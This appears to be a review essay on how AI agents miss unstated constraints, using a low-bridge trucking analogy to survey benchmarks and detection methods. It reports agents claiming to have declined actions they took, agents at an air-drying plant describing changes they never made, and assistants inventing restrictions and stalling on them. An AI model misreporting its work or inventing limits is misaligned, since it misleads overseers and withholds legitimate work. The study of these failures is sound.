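Agents did best when their list of tools lacked something the task required, a gap as easy to spot as a missing field in a router. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, as it often would for an agent that checked Indiana's bridge heights in both federal and state records.

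In many failures, the agent already had the relevant information. When the problem emerged during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined.

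The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### What the tool shows the agent

An agent's caution can depend on the wording of a tool's reply. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents, for example, to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two people had that name. They kept the request the same and varied the search results. The table shows how often agents cancelled anyway, or took the equivalent action in 15 other types of task. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

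| What exists and what the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only one shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two matches, both shown | 20% | 0% |

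Most earlier agents could report the number of records when asked separately, but many still acted on the one record they saw. The newest models always opened the second record and then stopped. When the search gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one.

A short proof by Zhao and colleagues shows that better reasoning cannot help an agent detect a second record if every lookup returns the same results whether one record exists or two. Everything the agent sees before its first question is the same in both cases, so its probability of acting is the same too. A route-planning agent faces the same limit if its map has the blank-value gap, returning nothing both for a road with no bridge and for a road whose bridge nobody has measured. The agent then has to trust both roads or question both.

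An instruction to act only on what the user's words authorise cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54 to 9 percent when the search count included a second record. But it also made most of them over-abstain, acting much less often when there was only one record. Changing the tool worked better in a simulated customer-service test. When a lookup by name and postcode returned another customer first, earlier agents altered the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A lookup that also checked the street kept task completion close to its usual rate, provided the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

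A user's false assurance can make agents more or less careful. When users wrongly said that a folder or similar record was empty, agents checked more often, and the share that went ahead despite a count showing that it was not fell from 67 to 28 percent. When users wrongly said that only one reservation existed, the share that went ahead rose from 65 to 78 percent. A driver's mistaken assurance could therefore have either effect, depending on what the agent can easily check.

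### Asking, stating an assumption or guessing

If a user doesn't describe the equipment, an agent can ask, state an assumption or fill the gap silently. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these habits in 18 models. Each model did 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user, and another model labelled its behaviour. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, with exceptions among the smaller versions. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled gaps silently. In one example of the possible harm, a user who relies on public transport books accommodation, then discovers that the travel plan assumed a car.

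The same difference appeared when a user's requirements could not all be met. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen and Google models more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear, like a "best effort" truck route without its warning flag.

Neither asking questions nor answering immediately is always better, since some users want a quick answer and find questions a nuisance. A stated assumption protects only users who notice it, and chatbot users often ignore warnings. A model's habits need to be observed, because its own description of them may be wrong. When Song and colleagues asked models to describe their habits, the descriptions matched the models' most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 measures.

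Older agents sometimes invented the missing detail. In one test from Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent asks a colleague for a list of meeting participants, and the colleague asks which department organised the meeting, which the agent has no way of knowing. Gemini 2.5 Flash went back to its user to ask, but GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model made up an answer. For a truck, the equivalent mistake would be to supply a plausible height that nobody had measured. *MIRAGE-Bench* froze tasks at moments like this and recorded each model's next step. The models that completed the whole test took a step unsupported by the information they had in 29 to 44 percent of cases. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and the model that scored the answers agreed with human judges only about three-quarters of the time.

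### Missing facts and invented rules

Personal assistants have more time to find information they were not given. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six systems managed simulated people's insurance, housing, work and family matters for 60 days at a time. They had to discover 192 problems from events and records, then resolve each one before a deadline. Success rates ranged from 23.6 percent for Grok to 61.6 percent for Astra, though Astra ran in a different software setup from the others.

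Missing or unassembled information was the main problem in 30.2 percent of the 1,936 classified failures. This category includes facts the assistant never retrieved and facts it read but did not combine. In another 21.3 percent, the assistant did not take an available action or did not adjust one that was not working. In 49.5 percent of all failures, the assistant had obtained the main facts in time, so more searching alone would not have prevented them.

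A further 18.9 percent involved restrictions that the assistant had invented. One assistant received a rejection and noted that it had to wait for another record, although the rejection included no such condition. It was still waiting days later. Inventing a restriction is the opposite of a permissive default and fits none of the five kinds of gap. The share ranged from 2.4 percent of Astra's classified failures to 29.8 percent of Qwen's. Human reviewers checked every classification, but in 21.3 percent of cases the records had too little detail to identify a main problem.

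### Agents on a real air-drying plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports a South Korean research institute's tests of agents on working industrial equipment. The institute's plant dries air for a test chamber, using commercial machines of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. Joo and Kim first gave four open-weight models nine tasks based on the plant's past data, such as explaining why a machine had stopped. Each task had a trap, which was the most plausible wrong conclusion.

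The agents avoided the trap in 60.5 percent of trials when given only the names and units of the measurements, and in 80.2 percent when the prompt included a text describing the plant's sensors, known faults and operating limits. In three tasks whose answer was in the text, the rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two tasks whose lessons were not in the text, it rose by 13 points in one and fell by three in the other. A larger model did not make up for missing facts about the plant. The smallest model, with nine billion parameters, scored higher with the text than the largest, with about 750 billion, scored without it.

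The agents seldom looked for facts that were not in the prompt. When they could search the plant's operating journal with a tool, they used it in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never used it. Joo and Kim then removed the lesson of a past incident from the prompt but left it in the journal. In one task, the agents had always identified a humidity reading stuck at zero as the trigger of a shutdown when the prompt included the lesson, but they earned only a third of the points for this without it. Adding the journal entry to the prompt restored the overall scores.

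Joo and Kim then let agents change settings on the running plant. Separate software checked every command against fixed limits before passing it on. The agents were told the goal, such as warming the chamber by 0.6°C, but not which setting they could change or by how much. In 14 runs they sent 61 commands, and the software blocked 25. Of those, 15 were for a forbidden setting, nine exceeded the total change allowed and one made too large a change in a single step.

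The agents had not been told these limits, so the refused commands are not evidence of carelessness. They do show that the agents were permissive by default, trying commands and learning about a limit only when the software blocked them. That is acceptable when a refusal does no harm, but not when the limit is discovered through damage, as when a truck driver learns a bridge's clearance by hitting it. The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs, and the software never let them exceed a limit.

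The agents' reports were less dependable. In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One sent no command for more than three hours, but during that time it described five changes and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer unsupported statements than GLM-5.2, the open-weight model used in most of the runs.

### Robots, laboratories and farms

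Robot planners rarely refuse an impossible or unclear instruction unless their prompt says they may. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models photographs of real scenes and instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or moving "the wooden block" when there are several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0 percent of the 6,069 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, declined 16.5 percent.

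The models refrained from acting most often when the object in the instruction was absent (41.3 percent) and least often when several objects matched the description (2.6 percent). In the ambiguous cases, they usually picked one. A robot in a workshop with two similar gas cylinders could do the same, and picking the wrong cylinder could have worse results than moving the wrong block.

When Yeke and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt telling Gemini Robotics that it could abstain, its abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 90.8 percent. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from a prompt that asked for a plan and did not mention refusing. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 percent. The improvement therefore does not show whether the robot would still carry out the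 instructions it should.

Household agents can also err by doing too much. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of a home with a robot and connected devices, agents intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene when needed, although one model, Gemma, often failed to act. Either mistake is more serious in a laboratory, because hazards such as transparent glassware are easy to miss and the harm is typically irreversible (*LABSHIELD*, 2026). Eight models scored between 23 and 51 percent on the experiment-safety questions in *LabOPBench* (2026), but there were only 21 of them.

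Physical limits also cause failures in agents that write their own control programs. In *OpenRUA* (2026), 18 percent of the failures involved the shape of the robot's gripper, contact forces or reach. In other failures, the agent completed and checked the task as it understood it, but the test required a threshold or position that the instruction had not mentioned.

As in trucking, the right advice in farming depends on location. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that general models give answers that are sound in one region but disastrous in another with different soil, climate or rules. Farmers often leave out the details that would reveal the problem. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), which builds a benchmark from Bangladeshi government publications, notes that real questions often omit the crop, or request a dose without enough information for a safe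 recommendation.

Reza and colleagues tested six models, which gave unsupported chemical advice in 4 to 7 percent of answers even when given the correct source passage. Training a model on the benchmark's farming data improved its general answers but made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. This exploratory finding suggests that specialised knowledge can fill one gap while making a model less cautious about others.

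### Do newer models do better?

On some tests, newer models do much better. The three newest models in the reservation study never acted when the search counted a second record, while 23 of the 36 earlier agents acted more than half the time. In AgentAbstain, the Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points from one generation to the next. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at holding back, though they completed more tasks. AgentAbstain tested only models from before the summer of 2026, so its 60 percent ceiling is weak evidence of what Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would achieve.

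DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance depended heavily on the test. It was slightly more selective than the human raters on the paired questions of Li and colleagues, but as an agent it passed only 37 percent of the task pairs of Liu and colleagues, fewer than the older DeepSeek V3.2. The paired questions present two options to choose between, whereas an agent has to notice during a longer task that there is a choice to make, which is closer to what a route planner would need to do.

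More reasoning before acting has also had opposite effects in different studies. In the reservation study, raising the reasoning effort of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from low to high cut its mistaken actions to below 5 percent, because the model opened the second record far more often. In the robot study, more reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to abstain. This is probably because the reservation agent could look up more information, while the robot planner had only a photograph and used the extra reasoning to work around the problem.

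### How far does the comparison with navigation hold?

The comparison holds best for the data and tools that an agent depends on. If a clearance is left blank in the data, the agent has no value to check against. If a tool returns the same reply for "no limit" and "unknown", the agent cannot tell from the reply when to be careful. In both cases the answer also looks normal to the user.

The comparison with a car router is misleading about how the failures occur. Given the same map and settings, a car router sends every truck under the same low bridge, so one test exposes the fault and one correction fixes it for everyone. An agent may catch the problem in one conversation and miss it in the next. If it overlooks the truck's height in one request out of 20, someone who tries the request ten times has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no mistake. Small changes in wording can also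 matter, as the car-wash prompts showed.

The comparison with car navigation also leaves out two kinds of agent error. A car router that lacks truck limits errs by allowing routes a truck can't use, whereas agents also apply constraints that don't exist. Making agents more cautious can therefore lead them to overlook fewer real constraints but invent more. Agents can also falsely report their own work, which a car router does not do; those at the Korean plant reported changes they had never made.

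Agents keep their advantage over routers when the user states the limit in ordinary language. *PortAgent* (2025), a system for dispatching vehicles at port terminals, includes a test in which a technician writes that one vehicle is extra tall and "can't get under the low bridge" between two points. The system has to turn this into a rule that bars the vehicle from that stretch. But the technician has supplied the constraint, so the test does not show whether an agent would account for the bridge without being told about it. Translating limits into routing rules is also not fully reliable. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a review, notes that models that write routing programs still fail substantially on difficult variants.

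An agent that has the constraint in writing may still fail to pass it to the route planner. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, includes an example in which a user asks for a safe route for hazardous cargo from Los Angeles to Las Vegas. The agent reads the shipping manifest correctly, including the words "Flammable Liquid", but then calls the route planner with the danger setting at zero, so the planner calculates a route for harmless goods.

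## How can an agent detect that it lacks a constraint?

An agent cannot detect a missing constraint through better reasoning if it would see the same thing whether or not the constraint existed. It needs either tools that show the difference or another source of information.

The examples below use the loaded 13-foot-6 rental truck that has to reach the warehouse by noon. The user doesn't give the truck's height, and the quickest road, B–D, runs under the 11-foot-8 bridge.

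### Required inputs and preconditions

A routing tool can require the vehicle's height as an input. If the agent leaves it out, the call fails with an error naming the missing input, and the agent has to ask for the height or look it up. Many tools check less than this. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) points out that a standard tool description explains how to call the tool but not when calling it is appropriate. A precondition adds this information by stating what must be true before an action, such as "the vehicle's height is known".

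Preconditions can be weak or strong, according to *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026). A line in the prompt telling the agent to ask for the height is weak, because nothing checks that it did. Code that rejects a call without a height is stronger. The strongest option is to withhold the car router, so that the agent cannot request a car route. *ToolGate* (2026) describes an intermediate design. Software keeps a record of established facts, skips any tool whose precondition the record does not satisfy, and checks the tool's result before adding it to the record.

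Where a check is placed can affect whether an agent is able to skip it. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that served bank customers and had to verify a customer's identity before changing any record. One agent moved through fixed phases and could make changes only after the verification phase. But the software sometimes misjudged which phase the conversation had reached, so the agent could skip the check. When Lim and colleagues attached the same condition to the tools that change records, they found no unauthorised changes in 467 cases, and task success held up. By the same logic, the height check belongs in the router, not in a stage of the conversation where the agent is supposed to ask.

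In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) automated much of the work of writing such checks for one branch of chemistry. They started from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field, how they relate and what rules they obey. Language-model agents turned it into a set of tools. Another agent then read papers on the synthesis of metal-organic polyhedra, a family of cage-like molecules, and could record its findings only through those tools. To record a temperature, for example, it had to call a tool that checked the number and unit against the ontology. If a required field was missing or the unit was invalid, the tool returned an explanation and the agent tried again.

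On 30 papers, 84 percent of what the agent recorded was correct, and it captured 81 percent of what human annotators had found. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the error messages, the agent recorded fewer complete synthesis steps and used placeholder values more often. In a router, a placeholder vehicle height of zero would make every road appear passable. The study covers only one ontology and one set of papers, and the tools can enforce only rules that the ontology contains. If an ontology of road journeys were written with cars in mind, the resulting tools would not require a vehicle height.

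*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts several kinds of limit on agents that search for new drugs. Each agent gets only the tools for its role, so one that reads the literature cannot start a resource-intensive simulation. Code checks the data passing between steps. Before a simulation of how a molecule fits a protein, for instance, it checks that the protein's file follows the standard format and has no missing side chains. The system also pauses at certain points for a scientist's input. In a run on Parkinson's disease, the scientist overruled the software's choice of binding site.

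Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification tasks correctly, compared with 20 for a rival system using the same language model. With a smaller model, the scores were 25 and 23. These scores don't measure how many missing constraints the checks caught. Cao and colleagues also report that agents running on open-source models often added inputs that a tool did not have or misunderstood the type of data it needed.

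Invented inputs are the main weakness of this approach. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) notes that an agent may make up a required value and wrongly believe that the call is valid. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) lists incomplete and ambiguous requests among the causes of such errors. If the agent fills in the required height with 11 feet because that sounds right for a rental truck, the router accepts the number and allows B–D, and nothing shows that the actual height is missing. To prevent this, the tool can require a source for the number and reject any height that matches neither what the user said nor a vehicle record.

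Checking inputs with a second language model is less dependable. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports that model judges accept correct values much less often when the text they see does not show those values directly, as with a vehicle ID from an earlier lookup. Giving the judge the full history helped with values from earlier steps, but not with values missing from that history. Such a judge would sometimes block a correct height that the agent had looked up.

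The router's reply also has to distinguish "no limit" from "unknown". In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as a product's stock level, and made every tool reply unusable. The model never answered dishonestly when the reply carried an error status. It did so 45 percent of the time when the reply carried a success status but the value was blacked out, usually by presenting a value that the reply could not support, and 8 percent of the time when the reply carried a success status and no data.

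None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined tells a model what to do when a tool fails. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent overall when a sentence added to the prompt required the model to write OK or FAILED for the retrieval before answering. Every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the results don't show how often the added sentence would make a model reject good data.

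For the truck, the router has to mark B–D's clearance as "unknown". If it treats the missing value as no restriction and returns an ordinary route, the agent has no failed retrieval to report.

Writing every precondition by hand is slow when there are hundreds of tools. Babu and Iyer had Claude Opus 4.8 infer preconditions from documentation and records of past runs in a simulated office. Agents shown only the tools suited to the current step completed 98 percent of 102 tasks with the inferred preconditions and 99 percent with preconditions written by people. But the records came mainly from successful runs, which show what a tool produces, while failed runs suggest a missing precondition. For example, an agent could not infer from a log of successful car trips that a route planner needs the vehicle's height.

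In the truck example, these checks work well when equipment hasn't been described or a clearance has been left blank. They can also stop a router from relaxing a limit it already has, provided that code rejects any route that breaks a limit. They cannot detect that the clearance recorded for B–D is wrong, and they don't help if nobody thought to require a height.

### An operational design domain and a monitor

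The designers of an automated vehicle state the conditions in which it should work, known as its operational design domain. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) explains that the domain covers fixed features such as road type, temporary ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. The international standard ISO 34503 arranges these conditions in a tree so that engineers and regulators can use the same terms. While the vehicle is in use, a monitor compares the current conditions with the domain. If they fall outside it, the system should refuse to start or should move to a safe state.

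The comparison is fairly easy to automate. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that translates the domain and the current situation into logical formulas, which a solver checks for a match. Identifying the current situation takes more work. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general models that process images and text could do it, using ten photographs of each of 232 conditions, from lane markings to types of hail. Given a plain list of the conditions, GPT-4o identified the right one in 40 percent of photographs. The rate rose to 73 percent when the prompt divided the list among five imaginary experts and told each how to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the same prompts.

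Ünal and colleagues consider 73 percent too low for a sensor on board a vehicle, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it is unsafe. However, they consider it useful for checking routes in advance, when a person can correct the errors. False alarms can also be dangerous if they make the vehicle stop unnecessarily in dense traffic. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well score higher.

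Detection is easier for a routing agent, because the user's words often describe the conditions. Suppose the domain of its car router is "passenger cars up to seven feet high on public roads". If the user mentions a "rental truck", the trip is outside this domain, so the monitor stops the agent from using the car router. This works without a height field or any knowledge of the bridge. The domain lists what is allowed, so anything unlisted is forbidden by default.

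The monitor fails if the user writes only "get me to the warehouse by noon" and the software assumes a car. To prevent this, the monitor must treat an unknown vehicle as outside the domain until the user confirms what it is. A truck router's domain includes trucks, so the monitor would not detect B–D's blank clearance unless the domain also required a recorded clearance for every bridge. Even then, it would not detect a recorded clearance that was wrong.

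### Listing the rules and looking them up

An agent can also work out which kinds of rule might apply and look for each one. For the truck, the procedure could be:

1. Describe the setting: a loaded rental truck on local roads.
2. List the classes of rule for that setting, such as height, weight, cargo and road closures.
3. Look up each class in an authoritative source, such as the state's clearance map.
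4. Mark each as found, not applicable or not found.
5. Keep every "not found" in the plan, so that no later step can read it as "no limit".

If the state's map lists no clearance for B–D, the agent writes "height limit: not found" next to that road. It also discovers that it needs the truck's height to apply a height limit.

Models are not good at writing the list from memory, and in the tests on paired questions, prompts that asked for it hardly helped. Overall scores can make such prompts look more useful than they are. On an earlier benchmark, one of them raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51 to 58 percent, but the whole gain came from questions whose constraint Li and colleagues had removed. On questions with a constraint, the model's accuracy fell from 67 to 57 percent.

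*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested four prompting strategies on ten models. On average, accuracy rose by one to four points where the constraint applied and fell by roughly 40 points where it did not. The prompts made models mention the constraint in most answers, whether or not it applied, and the models then tended to obey it, which probably explains the drop.

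The 40-point drop is probably exaggerated, because a single AI judge graded the answers. Li and colleagues found that a judge told about the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-free questions as wrong. When they graded without an AI judge, on question pairs that people had checked, asking for a list of conditions did far less harm. But both studies found that listing conditions rarely helps models catch constraints they would otherwise miss.

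Stating the constraint works better. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that adding one sentence with the relevant fact improved the accuracy of all 14 models they tested. GPT-5.4 rose from 82 to 94 percent and GPT-OSS-120B from 69 to 86 percent. A neutral sentence of the same length did not help. This favours taking the list of constraints from outside the model, for example from a carrier's checklist. The lookup should probably be compulsory, because the agents at the Korean air-drying plant seldom searched the journal they had.

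Searching can also fail. The banking benchmark that Lim and colleagues used has 698 documents, and a task requires about 19 of them on average. In its creators' tests, 2025 models scored at most 40 percent when they received exactly the right documents, and at most 26 percent when they had to search. The creators attributed about 23 percent of failures to poor searching and unwarranted assumptions, and about 4 percent to believing users' claims without checking them.

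Written guidance can partly make up for poor search results. Lim and colleagues gave some agents files describing the bank's procedures and how to search for documents. Among tasks where agents with and without the files got different results, those with the files did better on 42 percent when they already had the right documents, and on 63 percent when they had to search. A truck agent with patchy map data could likewise benefit from a page of instructions on which limits to check and where.

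Some requests are too vague for a lookup. Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, built an agent that labels a question as incomplete, ambiguous or normal, then rewrites it before a model answers. They call a question ambiguous if an all-knowing adviser would give more than one answer. A route request that leaves out the vehicle is arguably ambiguous in this sense, because a car and a truck need different routes. With two older models, rewriting gave better answers and shorter conversations, except when the question already had enough context. But rewriting can only fill gaps that the agent can resolve by reasoning, and the height of a particular truck isn't one of them.

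### Disagreement between answers

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, it is probably unsure. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If six of ten sampled routes use B–D and four go round by C, H is 0.67, and the agent has a reason to check. If all ten use B–D, H is zero, the same score as for ten correct answers.

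All ten routes will agree whenever they all leave out the same constraint. If the model leaves out the truck's height with probability q in each sample, independently of the others, the chance that all ten leave it out is q¹⁰.

| Chance of overlooking height in one sample | Chance that all ten overlook it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

Sampling therefore works when some of the model's outputs account for the constraint, but fails when almost none do. In the last row, every sample calls a router with no height field, and the routes agree because they come from the same calculation.

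In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated the same wrong answer. They scored detectors by the chance that a random wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some drop was inevitable because they selected these errors for agreement. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Resampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

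A second model can help if it has different blind spots. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues added signals from a second model to their detector, it scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on self-consistent errors. A second model may help less with unstated constraints than with trivia, because many models miss the same constraints, as the car-wash question showed. It also doesn't help if it gets its routes from the same map as the first model.

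### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain a constraint that its answer ignores. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from that activity. Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to recognise whether a constraint applied to a question, and the probes were right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the probes' readings correlated only weakly with the models' decisions (0.13 and 0.22). In principle, a probe could flag cases where the model's internal activity indicates that the truck may not fit but the model recommends B–D anyway.

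They also tested whether the internal signal could change the answer, by copying activity from a run where the prompt stated the constraint into one where it didn't. This shifted Qwen3-14B strongly towards the correct choice and barely changed its answers when no constraint applied. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, so a model does not always use a signal that a probe can read.

The probes' accuracy may overstate how well they detect constraints. The questions came from a benchmark, and Li and colleagues report that its versions with and without a constraint differ in length by about ten words on average. If the probe study's pairs differ in the same way, some of the accuracy could come from wording or length.

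Probes also have practical limits. They require access to the model's internal activity, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't provide. They also require training examples of the constraint, so someone must already have thought of it. A probe can't find the height of a truck that nobody has described to the model, or the clearance of a bridge that nobody has measured. Probes are therefore best suited to constraints that the model encodes but does not apply.

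### Contradictions from the surroundings

A plan implies facts about the world that an agent can check. The nine-minute route implies that a truck is allowed on B–D and will fit under the bridge. If the agent sees a "no trucks" sign at the turning, or a clearance sign for 11 feet 8 inches at the bridge, one of these is false. The agent can then stop without knowing which kind of gap produced the route. This works even if the database lists the clearance on B–D as 13 feet 8 inches, because the sign does not depend on the database.

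The agent has to see the sign, though. An agent on a phone may not be able to see the road, so it would have to ask the driver to report any height or truck restriction. An agent with a camera may miss the sign. In the photographs that Ünal and colleagues used, the four models recognised between 57 and 74 percent of signs. Some signs also come too late. On New York's parkways, there may be no exit between the sign and the bridge.

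For agents that work through software, the contradiction usually appears in a tool's output. In 97 of the 263 task pairs of Liu and colleagues, the problem became apparent only during the task, so no check of the request or the list of tools could have caught it. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing. The file's own data gave 2024, but the official register listed 2025. Of the problems tested, agents handled conflicting evidence like this worst. An agent failed if it carried out the action and merely mentioned its doubts.

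Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look things up, those that verify and those that change something. A developer could use these categories to make an agent compare its evidence before every call to a tool that changes something, much as a truck driver might check for signs before the last turning that avoids the bridge.

### Which method catches which gap

The table applies each method to the truck's journey. The columns are the five kinds of gap.

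| Method | No field for height | Clearance blank | Clearance wrong or stale | Truck not described | Limit held but not applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs and preconditions | No | Yes, if the tool returns "unknown" | No | Yes, unless the agent invents a height | Yes, if code rejects the route |
| Design domain and monitor | Yes, if the domain excludes trucks | Only if the domain requires a clearance | No | Yes, if an unknown vehicle counts as outside | No |
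| Listing and looking up rules | Yes, if the list includes height | Yes, if the agent marks it "not found" | Only if two sources disagree | Yes, if the list asks for the height | Sometimes |
| Disagreement between samples | Rarely | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Internal probes | No | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Contradictions from the surroundings | If the agent sees the sign in time | Same | Same | Same | Same |

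The entries are judgements based on how each method works, since nobody appears to have tested all the methods on the same set of missing constraints.

Wrong values are the hardest gap to catch. Suppose the truck router has a wrong clearance of 13 feet 8 inches on file for B–D and the user has given the correct truck height. Every check before departure passes: the required input is present, the truck is within the design domain, the lookup finds a clearance, and ten sampled routes agree. The first evidence of the error is the sign at the bridge. A second clearance record could reveal it earlier, but only if software compares the two figures, because agents often go ahead despite conflicting evidence.

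### Can a list of constraints ever be complete?

Most of these methods depend on someone having listed the required inputs, permitted conditions or classes of rule. McCarthy's qualification problem implies that no such list will be complete. An incomplete list can also suppress a correct guess. Babu and Iyer's system requires preconditions to come from a fixed vocabulary, so if a model generated "bridge clearance" and the vocabulary had no such term, the software would reject it or mark it invalid.

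The objection also applies to design domains. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft landing by camera, notes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the conditions a system will meet. If they could, they might not need a learned system.

An agent may only need to recognise that a tool was not made for its type of setting, without knowing which constraint is missing. For example, it can recognise that a car router was not made for trucks without having thought of low bridges, weight limits or parkway bans. There are also far fewer types of setting than constraints, so a list of supported settings is easier to write and check. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested showed some ability of this kind, as they did best when no available tool suited the task.

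For this to work, the developer has to define "unfamiliar" relative to the tool's intended use rather than the model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions from monitors that check whether the input resembles the training data, and notes that the two don't always agree. A language model's training data includes a lot about rental trucks, so a monitor that compared the request with that data wouldn't flag it. A monitor could detect the mismatch only by checking the request against a statement of what the car router is for.

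Recognising the type of setting also produces many false alarms. If a car route were unsafe for a truck on one trip in 50 (an invented figure), a monitor that stopped every truck would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a stop disrupts the driver. Asking for the vehicle's height is a minor interruption, while refusing to give any route could lead the driver to use another car app.

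Checking a setting against a definition such as "passenger cars on public roads" works least well when the setting looks ordinary. A family car with bicycles on the roof meets that definition, but it may no longer fit under the barrier of a parking garage. Adding a height limit to the definition would help only if the agent knew about the bicycles. The driver has no reason to mention them, and the agent sees nothing unfamiliar that would prompt it to ask.

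## When should an agent look up, ask, play safe or hand over?

An agent that suspects it lacks a constraint can look it up, ask the user, choose an option that is safe either way, hand the decision to someone else, or go ahead regardless. In principle, it should choose the option with the best expected outcome, counting interruptions to people as a drawback. But it rarely knows the probabilities needed for this comparison, and current agents are poor at choosing which questions to ask.

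### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a routing agent has no clearance on file for B–D, the quickest road to the warehouse. Let p be the probability that a bridge on that road is too low for the truck. In this invented example, a strike costs $200,000. Asking the driver, who may know the road, costs $5 in lost time and catches 60 percent of hazards. A truck-approved detour costs $40 in time and fuel. The expected costs are:

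- going ahead: 200,000p
- asking: 5 + 0.4 × 200,000p = 5 + 80,000p
- taking the detour: 40

(When the driver does report a low bridge, the truck still has to take the detour. That adds only a few cents to the average cost of asking.)

| Probability of a low bridge | Go ahead | Ask | Detour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 | $5.80 | $40 | Go ahead |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $13 | $40 | Ask |
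| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $85 | $40 | Detour |

Asking becomes cheaper than going ahead once 120,000p exceeds 5, which happens when p is above about 0.00004, or one trip in 24,000. The detour becomes cheaper than asking once 80,000p exceeds 35, which happens when p is above about 0.00044, or one trip in 2,300. Both thresholds are low because a strike costs 5,000 times as much as the detour, so even an agent that is 99.9 percent sure the road is clear should take the detour.

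An agent should usually look something up before asking, because a search interrupts nobody. If searching the state's bridge map costs ten cents and finds half of the low bridges, it pays for itself once p exceeds one in a million. Searching can add delay, though. The question-rewriting agents that Naik and colleagues built needed more model calls and sometimes responded more slowly. A search that finds nothing halves p in this example, so some risk remains and the agent has to compare the remaining options again.

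### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning a fact before acting. It equals the lowest expected loss without knowing the fact minus the lowest expected loss when knowing it. The agent should ask if this value is greater than the loss caused by asking.

In the truck example, the driver's answer is worth most when p is 0.0002. Going ahead then has the same expected cost as the detour, $40. A free answer from the driver would reduce the expected cost to $16, so the answer is worth $24, well above the $5 it costs. Once p reaches 0.0005, the answer is worth nothing, because the driver misses 40 percent of hazards and the agent should take the detour even if the driver says the road is clear.

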